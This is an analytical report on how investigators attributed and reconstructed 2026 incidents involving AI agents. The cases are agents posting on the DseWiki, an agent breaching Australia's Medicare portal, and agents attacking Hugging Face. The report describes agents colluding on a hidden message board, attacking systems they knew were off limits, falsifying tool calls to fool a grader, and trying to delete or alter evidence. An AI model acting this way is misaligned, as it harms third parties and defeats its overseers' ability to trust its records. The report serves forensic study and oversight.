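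The cloud logs show that the intruder ran nine models on the victim's account, including versions of Claude and DeepSeek. Brucato and Clark describe this as a later stage of the attack, so it doesn't explain who or what wrote the earlier code. The intruder had first checked that the victim wasn't recording what users sent to the models, so the logs identify the models but don't include the requests. The account in the logs is also the victim's, not the intruder's. Stolen access can therefore leave investigators with nearly the same problem as a private model, even when a provider hosts the model and keeps account records.

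Retellings of the case easily lose these uncertainties. Brucato and Clark wrote that the signs "suggest" the use of language models. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its public incident monitor, states as fact that the attackers used them. A researcher who used such entries to count AI-assisted attacks would treat some inferences as established facts.

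Even if the intruder did use AI, that does little to identify them. Brucato and Clark thought the Serbian comments in the code probably indicated the intruder's origin. But they also thought a language model had written that code, and a model can write comments in whatever language its user requests. The comments may still reflect the language in which the intruder gave instructions, and the intruder also used "stevan", a Serbian first name, in the name of a server. The intruder could easily have planted both clues. The IP addresses were little help because they changed with each request, and the activity was spread across 19 identities in the victim's cloud account. Finding the same scripts on a suspect's computer would be far better evidence than the language or the name.

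## Unmarked agents on a German wiki and an Australian government site

In mid-2026, AI agents left thousands of messages on a little-used German wiki, and another agent retrieved internal files from an Australian government website. Apparently nobody had told the agents to do these things. They carried no known watermark, so outsiders had to work out who ran them from names, network addresses and timing. The main question about the wiki was whose agents had posted there. OpenAI admitted that the agent on the Australian site was its own, and the dispute in that case was about what the agent had done.

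### What the agents left on DseWiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents. Most of them were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old wiki for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale wrote the report with three other researchers.

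The agents appeared to be working through timed research tasks, each usually with five questions to answer using the web. Their developer had meant them to read websites but not write on them. On the wiki, they asked one another for answers, shared results and exchanged ways around their restrictions. They first posted there on 24 May, became much more active on 16 June and almost stopped on 22 June.

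The posts almost certainly came from AI. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that users who called themselves and each other agents made more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, working at superhuman speed. At the wiki's earlier rate of two edits a year, people would have made about 0.2 edits in the same month, so the researchers are very unlikely to have mistaken many human posts for those of agents.

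The wiki also preserved the evidence well. It keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, even if a moderator later deletes the page, and its public logs include network addresses. The researchers' copy of the posts is easier to read but weaker as evidence. They rebuilt deleted pages, removed personal information and left out posts they thought people had written, so a court would probably want the original database. Neither version contains the agents' reasoning text, which only OpenAI has. The researchers acknowledge that this text would probably reveal much more about what the agents were trying to do.

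### Names, network addresses and visits

About half the users had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anybody can type such a name, and collusion.wiki reports that the agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators. A model may also misidentify its developer, for example because that developer trained it on answers from another company's model. The names are still some evidence of a link with OpenAI, because a hoaxer would have little reason to post thousands of research notes on a nearly abandoned wiki.

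Network addresses are harder to fake. According to collusion.wiki, 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. But anyone with a credit card can rent computers on Azure. Suppose OpenAI's agents would run there 90% of the time and other companies' agents 30% of the time. The Azure addresses would then triple the odds that the agents were OpenAI's, which is still far from conclusive. Having 15,000 edits instead of one adds little evidence, because whoever ran the agents probably chose the cloud service once for all of them.

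An address also identifies only the last computer that handled a request. Some of the agents' traffic came through other cloud companies or Tor, an anonymity network, and those addresses are almost no help in finding the operator.

OpenAI's fetch tool, which opens web pages for its models, read pages on the wiki within minutes of the edits. This is better evidence of a link with OpenAI, because the requests came from the company's own system and very few people would have been looking at new pages on DseWiki. However, a customer's agent or a person who pastes a link into ChatGPT might also use the tool.

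Addresses that the researchers associate with OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents' posts almost stopped the next day, after they had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days. If they had been equally likely to stop on any of those 30 days, the chance of their stopping on the day of the first visit or the day after would have been about 1 in 15. The timing suggests a connection, but the agents may have stopped because their task ended.

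On 26 June, 33 addresses related to OpenAI visited the wiki. They may not represent 33 people, but the burst is hard to explain unless people at OpenAI were discussing the site. They could have been discussing it because strange agents had taken it over, which is why outsiders discussed it later.

### OpenAI's own agents or a customer's

The agents chose the names and the wiki's server recorded the addresses, so a mistake in one would not automatically cause a mistake in the other. The clues are partly independent in that sense, but much less so as evidence of who the operator was.

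A customer could have rented computers on Azure and used them to run agents based on OpenAI's models. The agents might have named themselves after OpenAI and opened pages with its fetch tool. OpenAI's staff could have noticed, visited the wiki and closed the customer's account, which would have stopped the posts. This would explain the names, the addresses, the page reads and the visits, so the four clues together do little more to rule it out than one would alone.

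The content of the posts is evidence against the story, since timed rounds of obscure questions look like a developer's tests of its own models, though other companies test models too. Better evidence came from two people familiar with the matter, who told Seetharaman and Satter that the agents were OpenAI's and that company officials had known about the incident for weeks. Their knowledge did not depend on the wiki's logs, but readers cannot check who they were.

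OpenAI first responded that it could not meaningfully comment on a report it had not seen. Cable, Chiu and colleagues note in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026) that it later publicly confirmed the agents were its own. The confirmation is stronger evidence than any of the clues, because OpenAI has the transcripts and had good reasons not to admit responsibility. It does not prove that OpenAI's agents wrote all 18,000 posts, some of which were on other sites.

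### Tracing the agents to other websites

Volunteers soon began looking for more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to an AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, a group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. At the time, the volunteers had not linked most of these sites to any company.

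A search like this can find new posts but does little to identify their author. If someone selects posts because they resemble the ones on DseWiki, the resemblance is not independent evidence that the same operator was responsible. The volunteers would need evidence they had not searched for, such as a matching network address.

In a study published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, Cable and colleagues used records from urlquery.net, a security service that opens links and publishes a report on each one. They released a dataset of tens of thousands of requests that appear to come from agents. Among these they found attempts to hack three public data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, a statistics site called Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded.

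They linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the DseWiki agents by shared targets, tactics and timing. They made no such direct link for New Mexico.

Shared targets can mislead investigators, because agents that run the same public benchmark will visit the same sites regardless of who operates them. An entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a list of cases, describes MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried to get past website restrictions during public benchmark runs. These models come from three developers, none of them OpenAI. Shared tactics can also mislead, because two unrelated agents may discover the same trick, or one may read about it on a public wiki.

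The timing is more persuasive. Thousands of requests on urlquery.net used the same technique, and they fell sharply on the same day as the wiki activity. A single operator shutting down a set of agents would explain both drops. A new restriction at urlquery.net could explain only the drop in requests, because it would not have stopped agents from posting on DseWiki.

The target in the Australian case was also unusually specific. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a DseWiki message of 21 June in which an agent asks for the institute's data on subsidised medicines in local areas of Victoria. The attempts Cable and colleagues found took place on 20 and 21 June. OpenAI later said that one of its models had been researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Very few unrelated people or agents would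 have wanted such similar figures in the same week.

Cable and colleagues are fairly confident about activity from 6 March 2026 onward, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly elaborate ways to get them. They have only moderate confidence in their evidence from November 2025, which consists of bursts of simpler requests for Thai government data and theme park statistics. The targets match later ones, but a person with a script could have made these requests. Cable and colleagues say the whole sequence is consistent with agents learning the behaviour during training, but does not prove it.

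### A task that anyone could have set

A week later, many of the same researchers published a second study, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), based partly on records from the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt. The largest case in the study is a burst of more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. More than 10,000 of the requests contained a tag that began with "oai".

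Of the tagged requests, 99.6% used a combination of search terms that matched one question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors per student who reported racial harassment. The researchers could therefore identify the agents' probable task, almost word for word, without seeing their instructions.

But Google has published the benchmark, so any company could have set the task. The tag suggests OpenAI. Like a user name, it is a label the sender chose, but it is a little more convincing because it was in web addresses where few people would look.

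The same study covers 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which were apparently attempts to find or exploit weaknesses. They resembled activity that the researchers had attributed to OpenAI and came in the same months, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute them to the company. Their caution was sensible, because similar tactics in the same period could come from any operator whose agents had similar tasks.

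Website owners can often learn more than outside researchers because they have their own server logs. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the organisation behind Wikipedia found unpublished edits by OpenAI agents and failed attempts to misuse its note-taking service. It described other agents that kept notes there as "likely operated by OpenAI". Wikimedia also said that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

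A server log is good evidence that the requests arrived, but Greig's report does not explain how Wikimedia connected them to OpenAI, and OpenAI did not respond to Greig's questions. Showing that the requests contributed to the outage would take further evidence, such as the agents' share of the load at the time. Wikimedia found no sign that the agents had used its sites to coordinate or had stolen information.

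### When nobody can name the operator

Transluce lists two cases from October 2026 with the words "Model and operator unknown". In one, agents apparently searched five archives of historical newspapers. In the other, agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers could see what the agents were trying to do, and in the second case which benchmark the question came from, but this was not enough to identify a company.

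OpenAI has admitted to several similar cases, but that is not enough reason to attribute these to it. A company that reviews its records and discloses what it finds will be the one outsiders know most about. If investigators attribute every unexplained case to that company, they will overlook other operators, and each attribution will make the next seem better supported.

Missing records also limit what anyone can conclude about harm. Majid and colleagues, from the company Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours examining the agents' activity using only public data. They found agents looking for exposed files but no evidence that those attempts had succeeded. Some records of the agents' activity were erased or inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data. The urlquery.net study has the same limitation, because the service also offers private scans that outsiders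 cannot see.

### The dispute over the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government site that produces reports on medical services and spending on medicines. The agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 23 September.

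Albanese said the agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public files after getting around blocks that had repeatedly stopped its requests. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend, but did not specify them. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, compared Albanese's account with copies of the site's code in the Internet Archive and found that the code directed visitors to a guest service that required no login. The agent might therefore have only followed the site's instructions. As of 25 September, neither the government nor OpenAI had released the agent's logs.

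Two more detailed accounts from OpenAI have since appeared. One is its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length. The other is the email of 10 September, parts of which appear in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Albanese's account | Martin's possible explanation | OpenAI's account |
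|---|---|---|
| The agent got around blocks that had refused it | The site sent visitors to a guest service without a login | The agent made the server carry out instructions, without an account or password |
| It saw internal file names | The site's public code may have listed them | It obtained a list of files and read parts of internal program files and settings |
| It wrote files to the server | The site made chart images automatically | It created a small test file and read it back |

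OpenAI's account makes an entirely innocent explanation unlikely. A visitor who requests a chart does not normally create a test file or run commands on the server, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate what its agent did. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the site had a vulnerability, though this does not by itself show that the agent used it.

Martin's reading of the code may be partly right. If the site let guests in without a password, the agent could have entered without breaking any rule and gone too far afterwards. But the archived file Martin links to dates from April 2025, 14 months before the incident, and the settings may have changed since then. The code a site sends to visitors also can't show everything the server would accept or refuse.

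OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether the model accessed credentials. In the email of 10 September, its security team said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. In the statement that Gibson quotes, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI may have discovered more in the 18 days between the two, or used the word "credentials" in different senses. Either way, a provider's summary is a poor substitute for the records it is based on.

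In November the government released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. They help show who knew about the breach and when, but they are not a record of what the agent did. The agent's transcript is not known to have been made public.

### Records that would settle it

Most of the remaining questions have answers in a few kinds of record, some held by OpenAI and others by Services Australia:

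- The agent's instructions would show what OpenAI had told it about permitted sources. OpenAI says that its models should answer such questions from published statistics, which may describe the purpose of the exercise more than the wording of the prompt.
- The exact requests, in order and with times, would show whether the agent used the guest service as an ordinary visitor would, and when it began to do something else.
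- The refusals would test Albanese's account. Web servers normally use different codes for a page that a visitor may not see, a page that does not exist and a fault in the server. Only the first of these clearly tells a visitor to stay out.
- The server's responses would show which files the agent received and whether they contained credentials.
- The files the agent wrote, with their creation times, would distinguish a test file from an automatic chart.
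- The reasoning text might show whether the agent had interpreted a refusal as a prohibition or as a technical problem, although models often leave out what influenced them.

OpenAI should have a record of the requests and responses in the agent's transcript, and Services Australia should have one in its server logs. If the two records agree, they would be convincing, because the parties have different interests and recorded the events separately. A request that appears only in the server logs might come from another visitor or from agent activity that OpenAI did not save.

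Another OpenAI agent found an exposed access key for a reporting system at the Victorian health department and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's access policies. Even with complete logs, investigators might not be able to tell whether the access was authorised without seeing those policies.

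OpenAI's judgement of what counts as public access also affected what it disclosed. It told the Australian government about the health institute later than it might have because the activity there "seemed consistent with public access", according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. Cable and colleagues had found such attempts in public records, so outside evidence can help correct a provider's first assessment even when the provider knows far more.

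At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed Services Australia, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had documented the incident only by 12 August, after a retrospective search. By October it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

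The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that AI developers have the clearest view of how their models behave, and recommended considering mandatory reporting.

### What a text watermark would have added

The wiki posts were ordinary text, so they could have carried an output watermark if OpenAI had applied one to its internal agents. Many were probably too short to test individually, but an examiner could have combined them.

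Take the green-list test with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, and suppose that the watermark raises the share of green tokens in these posts only from 25% to 28%. A single post of 20 tokens would have an expected $z$ of about 0.3, which is no evidence at all. For 1,000 such posts the expected score is

$$z=\frac{5{,}600-5{,}000}{\sqrt{0.25\times0.75\times20{,}000}}\approx 9.8$$

which chance could hardly produce in unmarked text. The examiner would first have to remove repeats, since the agents copied answers from one another. The result would also apply to the collection as a whole, so it could not show that any particular post came from OpenAI.

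A watermark would have made it much easier to rule out a hoax or another company's model. It would have been less useful for deciding whether the agents belonged to OpenAI or one of its customers, unless OpenAI used a separate key for its internal agents. Outsiders would also have needed OpenAI to run the detector or give them access to it.

A text watermark would have added almost nothing in the Medicare portal case. The agent sent requests to a server, and requests leave little of the freedom in word choice that a watermark needs. OpenAI had already admitted that the agent was its own. A watermark also cannot show whether the server refused a request or what it sent back.

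### Signed web requests

Wikimedia wants AI companies to run their agents in a way that lets website owners "easily identify" them. A cryptographic signature on each request would come closer to this than a watermark. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for such signatures, works as follows:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
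2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign selected parts of the request, such as the name of the site it is visiting. The signature includes the times when it was created and when it expires.
3. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, somebody with the operator's private key signed that request.

Any agent can already give a company's name when it requests a page, but an impostor can give the same name. Without the private key, though, the impostor can't produce a valid signature. Signatures also make the network address much less important, so an agent on rented Azure computers would be as easy to identify as one in OpenAI's offices.

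Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites for other companies, began promoting Web Bot Auth in 2025. That year OpenAI started signing requests from ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web for its users, and Amazon added signing to a browser service for agents. But signing is voluntary, and the experimental agents in these incidents were not part of a public product.

A signature identifies whoever holds the key, which may not be specific enough for an investigator. If OpenAI used one key for its own agents and all its customers' agents, a signed post on DseWiki would not have shown whether OpenAI or a customer was the operator. Separate keys for internal research and for each large customer would show this, but would somewhat reduce customers' privacy.

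A signature that covers only the site's name and the time would show that an agent visited, but not which page it requested or what it sent, so someone could alter those details in the log without invalidating the signature. For the signature to serve as evidence of what the agent did, the operator would have to sign the full address and the content of the request, and the website would have to store both with the signature and the public key. Many ordinary server logs keep only part of this.

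Agents that reach a site through another service are harder to identify. Arquivo.pt, for example, makes its own request when somebody asks it to archive a page, so the site receives a request from the archive rather than the agent. The site would receive the agent's signature only if the archive passed it on. An attacker who runs a private model can also leave requests unsigned, so a missing signature would not rule anyone out.

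OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and now gives its models stored copies of web pages. Agents that work this way send no requests to outside sites. If the agent of 19 June had signed its requests, Services Australia could have known that day which company to contact, provided somebody had checked the logs. It learned this from an email 83 days later. Even with signed requests, it would have needed OpenAI's transcript to find out what the agent had been trying to do.

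## Agent transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face

About three weeks after the Medicare breach, a much larger group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company that runs a public library of AI models and datasets. This time OpenAI gave three outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts. The case is the best public test so far of what investigators can establish about a real incident from decision lineage.

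In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that these agents ran commands on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

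The agent counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### What OpenAI handed over

The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had three main kinds of evidence:

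- A copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, because a single entry could hold very little. The rest included about 63,000 ordinary messages.
- About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning text. Many were millions of tokens long.
- Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, who described what they had seen and how they had assembled the data.

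The board shows what the agents told one another, but not whether it was true or whether any agent acted on it. The transcripts can show both if an investigator can work out which agent wrote each message and which agents read it.

### Matching messages with agents

Agents signed their messages with names they had chosen, and nothing stopped one from using another's name. On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, but by the end of that day only 429 messages had been signed this way.

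Wijk and colleagues therefore searched the transcripts for the tool call that posted each message. A transcript that contains this call identifies the writer, whatever name the agent used. To find readers, they looked for agents that retrieved a message and then acted in response.

They could not do this by hand for the whole board, so AI software went through the transcripts one context window at a time, picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, and matched the two lists across agents. This produced about 110,000 messages, far more than the board held, partly because the software counted some messages twice and included failed attempts to post. The resulting set is useful for following an instruction from one agent to another, but less reliable for counting messages.

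The search for Hugging Face credentials is an example of such a chain. At about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, the agent that had founded the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether any other agent had credentials. The next morning, an agent called 38148c found some exposed online and posted them. Its reasoning text mentions needing to report back to MARB051, a third agent that had probably given it the assignment. Wijk and colleagues were not certain of this detail because they added it after leaving OpenAI's premises, when they could no longer consult the transcript.

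### Reconstructing the times

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not recover the timestamps within the time and computing power available. Without them, an investigator would know the order of one agent's actions but could not easily tell when they happened relative to the actions of 1,200 other agents.

Wijk and colleagues used moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example because it asked the computer for the date. They then assumed that the agent had worked at a steady pace between two such moments. If it saw the time $t_a$ at step $a$ and $t_b$ at step $b$, the estimate for a step $k$ between them is

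$$t_k=t_a+\frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b-t_a)$$

An agent that saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160 would thus have reached step 120 at about 10:10.

Each test of the method hid a known time, estimated it from neighbouring times, and compared the two. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the tests mostly measured accuracy where the method works best. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions. For ten of them, agents had seen the time, and those times were accurate to within seconds. The other ten times were estimates, which were accurate to within a few minutes.

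These errors are too small to affect the order of events hours apart, but they matter when investigators want to know which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool calls shortly before the agent whose technique spread across the board. Wijk and colleagues say that inaccurate times could explain this apparent order.

### What a sample of 100 messages can show

To find out how much of the agents' activity was missing, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files. They had an AI system search every transcript for the origin of each one. It found the exact tool call for 93 messages, and the agent but not the call for six more. It could not trace the last one. (Their table of these results adds up to 101, so one of the smaller counts is probably off by one.)

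They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim. If 99 of 100 sampled messages have a known author, the 95% confidence interval for the true share extends down to about 94.6%. For messages with a known tool call, the interval is about 86% to 97%.

A random sample of 100 messages is good for estimating how much is missing but poor for ruling out something rare. If 1% of the 63,000 messages came from agents outside the dataset, the sample would include none of them 37% of the time. If a dozen messages described a separate, more serious attack, the sample would miss all of them about 98% of the time.

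The sample also covers only messages on the main board. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address, so an agent that communicated only in other ways would be missing from both the transcripts and the test. The researchers did find agents exchanging files through outside services, but their searches suggested that these exchanges were a small part of the total.

The same kind of test had already exposed a much bigger gap. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues took 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three of them to these transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then tested about 300 messages and traced 25%. It later provided the larger set. The researchers did not learn until then that agents had successfully falsified tool calls,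 so the gap had hidden one of their most important findings.

### What the agents were looking for

About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

Hugging Face would have found it very hard to guess the agents' stated reasons for the attack. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve as intended, because the specified flaw does not let an attacker reach the flag. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags anyway. But they had read the paper that introduced the benchmark and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. They hoped that private data on Hugging Face would show how this grader worked. OpenAI had used no such check, so the agents could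 have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Wijk and colleagues had AI software label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Stated reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
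| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The software labelled about 60 agents as mainly interested in the grader and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or transcripts. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on solutions, describing the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. The table partly supports both accounts, but the researchers did not have time to check the labels in detail. An agent's stated reasons also do not necessarily show what caused its behaviour.

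Some evidence that impossible tasks played a role does not depend on reasoning text. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If difficulty had nothing to do with joining the board, the two percentages should have been much closer.

### Who told the agents to attack

OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw. The instructions to attack Hugging Face came from other agents. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning text that Hugging Face was off limits, and one wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", but very few stopped for this reason.

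Before the attack, the agent that sent the most assignments had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget of computing time. It began to direct other agents after the founder sent it a file of notes. While active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it, sometimes through intermediaries. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

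The main coordinators of the attack itself, on 11 July, were several other agents, including the first to run a command on Hugging Face's servers. A list of assignments therefore identifies organisers at different stages, but no single agent that ordered the whole operation.

The chain of instructions also leaves out the people whose decisions made the attack possible, most of whom appear only in OpenAI's report. On 27 June staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an earlier message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of the package store. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It had also trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Working out who is answerable requires the records of these decisions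 as well as the transcripts.

### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls. These calls may show a command that never ran or a result that the command did not produce. The agents were trying to convince the grader that they had obtained their flags honestly. The researchers found only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive human investigators.

A transcript is normally first-hand evidence that an agent ran a command. Once the agent can change what reaches the transcript, an investigator needs another record to confirm any later tool call in it. The best confirmation would come from a system the agent did not control, such as the server that received its request.

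All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. The agents discussed these tests openly in their reasoning text, and the transcripts also show how they prepared them. The tests are therefore unlikely to have distorted the main account of the attack. In future cases, an agent that did not write about its intentions would be harder to catch.

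The 7% is a minimum, because the AI search that produced it missed several known cases, including one by the board's founder. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and many tried to delete evidence that they had already seen a flag. The researchers found no successful deletion. The logs that agents could edit were separate from the ones OpenAI supplied.

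OpenAI's report seems to contradict part of this, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. OpenAI may have been referring to a different set of logs, or only to attempts to change earlier entries. As the two statements stand, Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence because they give specific examples from transcripts that OpenAI provided.

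### Activity missing from the record

Most of the transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity. The isolated software environments in which the agents ran sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the most recent part of the transcript. The researchers estimate that these resets erased 3% to 4% of activity after agents found the board. One agent came across its own messages on the board and wrote that it did not remember sending them.

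Other transcripts stop too soon. In one case, a message appeared on the board two hours after its author's transcript ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The researchers suspect that an outside process shut them down, but do not know which one. A record of OpenAI's actions that night might explain why the agents stopped.

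The copy of the board has a weakness in its chain of custody. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held the board, so they could have edited or deleted messages. The researchers found several failed attempts to do so in their transcripts and no successful ones, but they had no transcripts from 19 July, when the agents got this access. A tamper-evident log could have shown whether any messages had been changed or deleted.

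The outside researchers also had only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI moved to a new package store and, by its own account, erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI's report says the company preserved the old store's storage, and it gives exact times for individual posts from May and June. Some evidence of the earlier board evidently survived, but the researchers did not examine it.

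### Using one of the models as an analyst

Reading all 1,300 transcripts in six days would have been impossible. Even if they averaged only a million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

This meant that a model was analysing evidence about other copies of itself. Of the 1,196 transcripts in the final selection, 122 came from agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

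They did catch ordinary mistakes in the model's work. The model left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, and in another case it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make it clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

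Mistakes of this kind affect some findings more than others. A person can look up a quoted message or an exact tool call to confirm it. A statement that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much harder to confirm, because the software may have missed cases. The researchers' first search for deception, for example, missed the falsified tool calls.

Investigators could measure this problem by hiding known cases among the transcripts and counting how many the software finds. They could also repeat the search with another developer's model. Hugging Face had used such a model, but for a different reason. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent its logs to leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also avoided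 sending stolen credentials to other companies. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days, but gives no error rate.

### Comparing three accounts of the attack

Hugging Face published that disclosure on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents might be responsible. It had recorded more than 17,000 events and correctly concluded that a large group of AI agents was behind them. It did not know which model the agents used, and suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. Most of the agents instead used an unreleased model running on its developer's own computers.

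On 20 July OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. This suggested that OpenAI's agents were involved but did not prove it, since several credentials had been exposed online where other attackers could have found them. Hugging Face then reported that its own evidence included the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use either.

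Later publications allow dates and times to be compared. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts from Hugging Face's 27 July report, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives some of the report's dates. All times in the table are UTC.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finds Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 | – |
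| Agent reads data from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July |
| Agent runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 July |
| Busiest day | 11 July, by messages | – | 11 July, with 7,677 of about 17,600 actions |
| Hugging Face cuts off access | 13 July | – | 13 July |

The first two columns draw on overlapping sources, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be. Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's transcripts and relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details, and OpenAI drew on Wijk and colleagues' investigation for its own report. Hugging Face's records are a better check because the company collected them separately. Its first disclosure, written before the two companies compared evidence, described a malicious dataset and an attack that spread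 over a weekend. The transcripts show the same method, and the timing also fits because 11 July was a Saturday.

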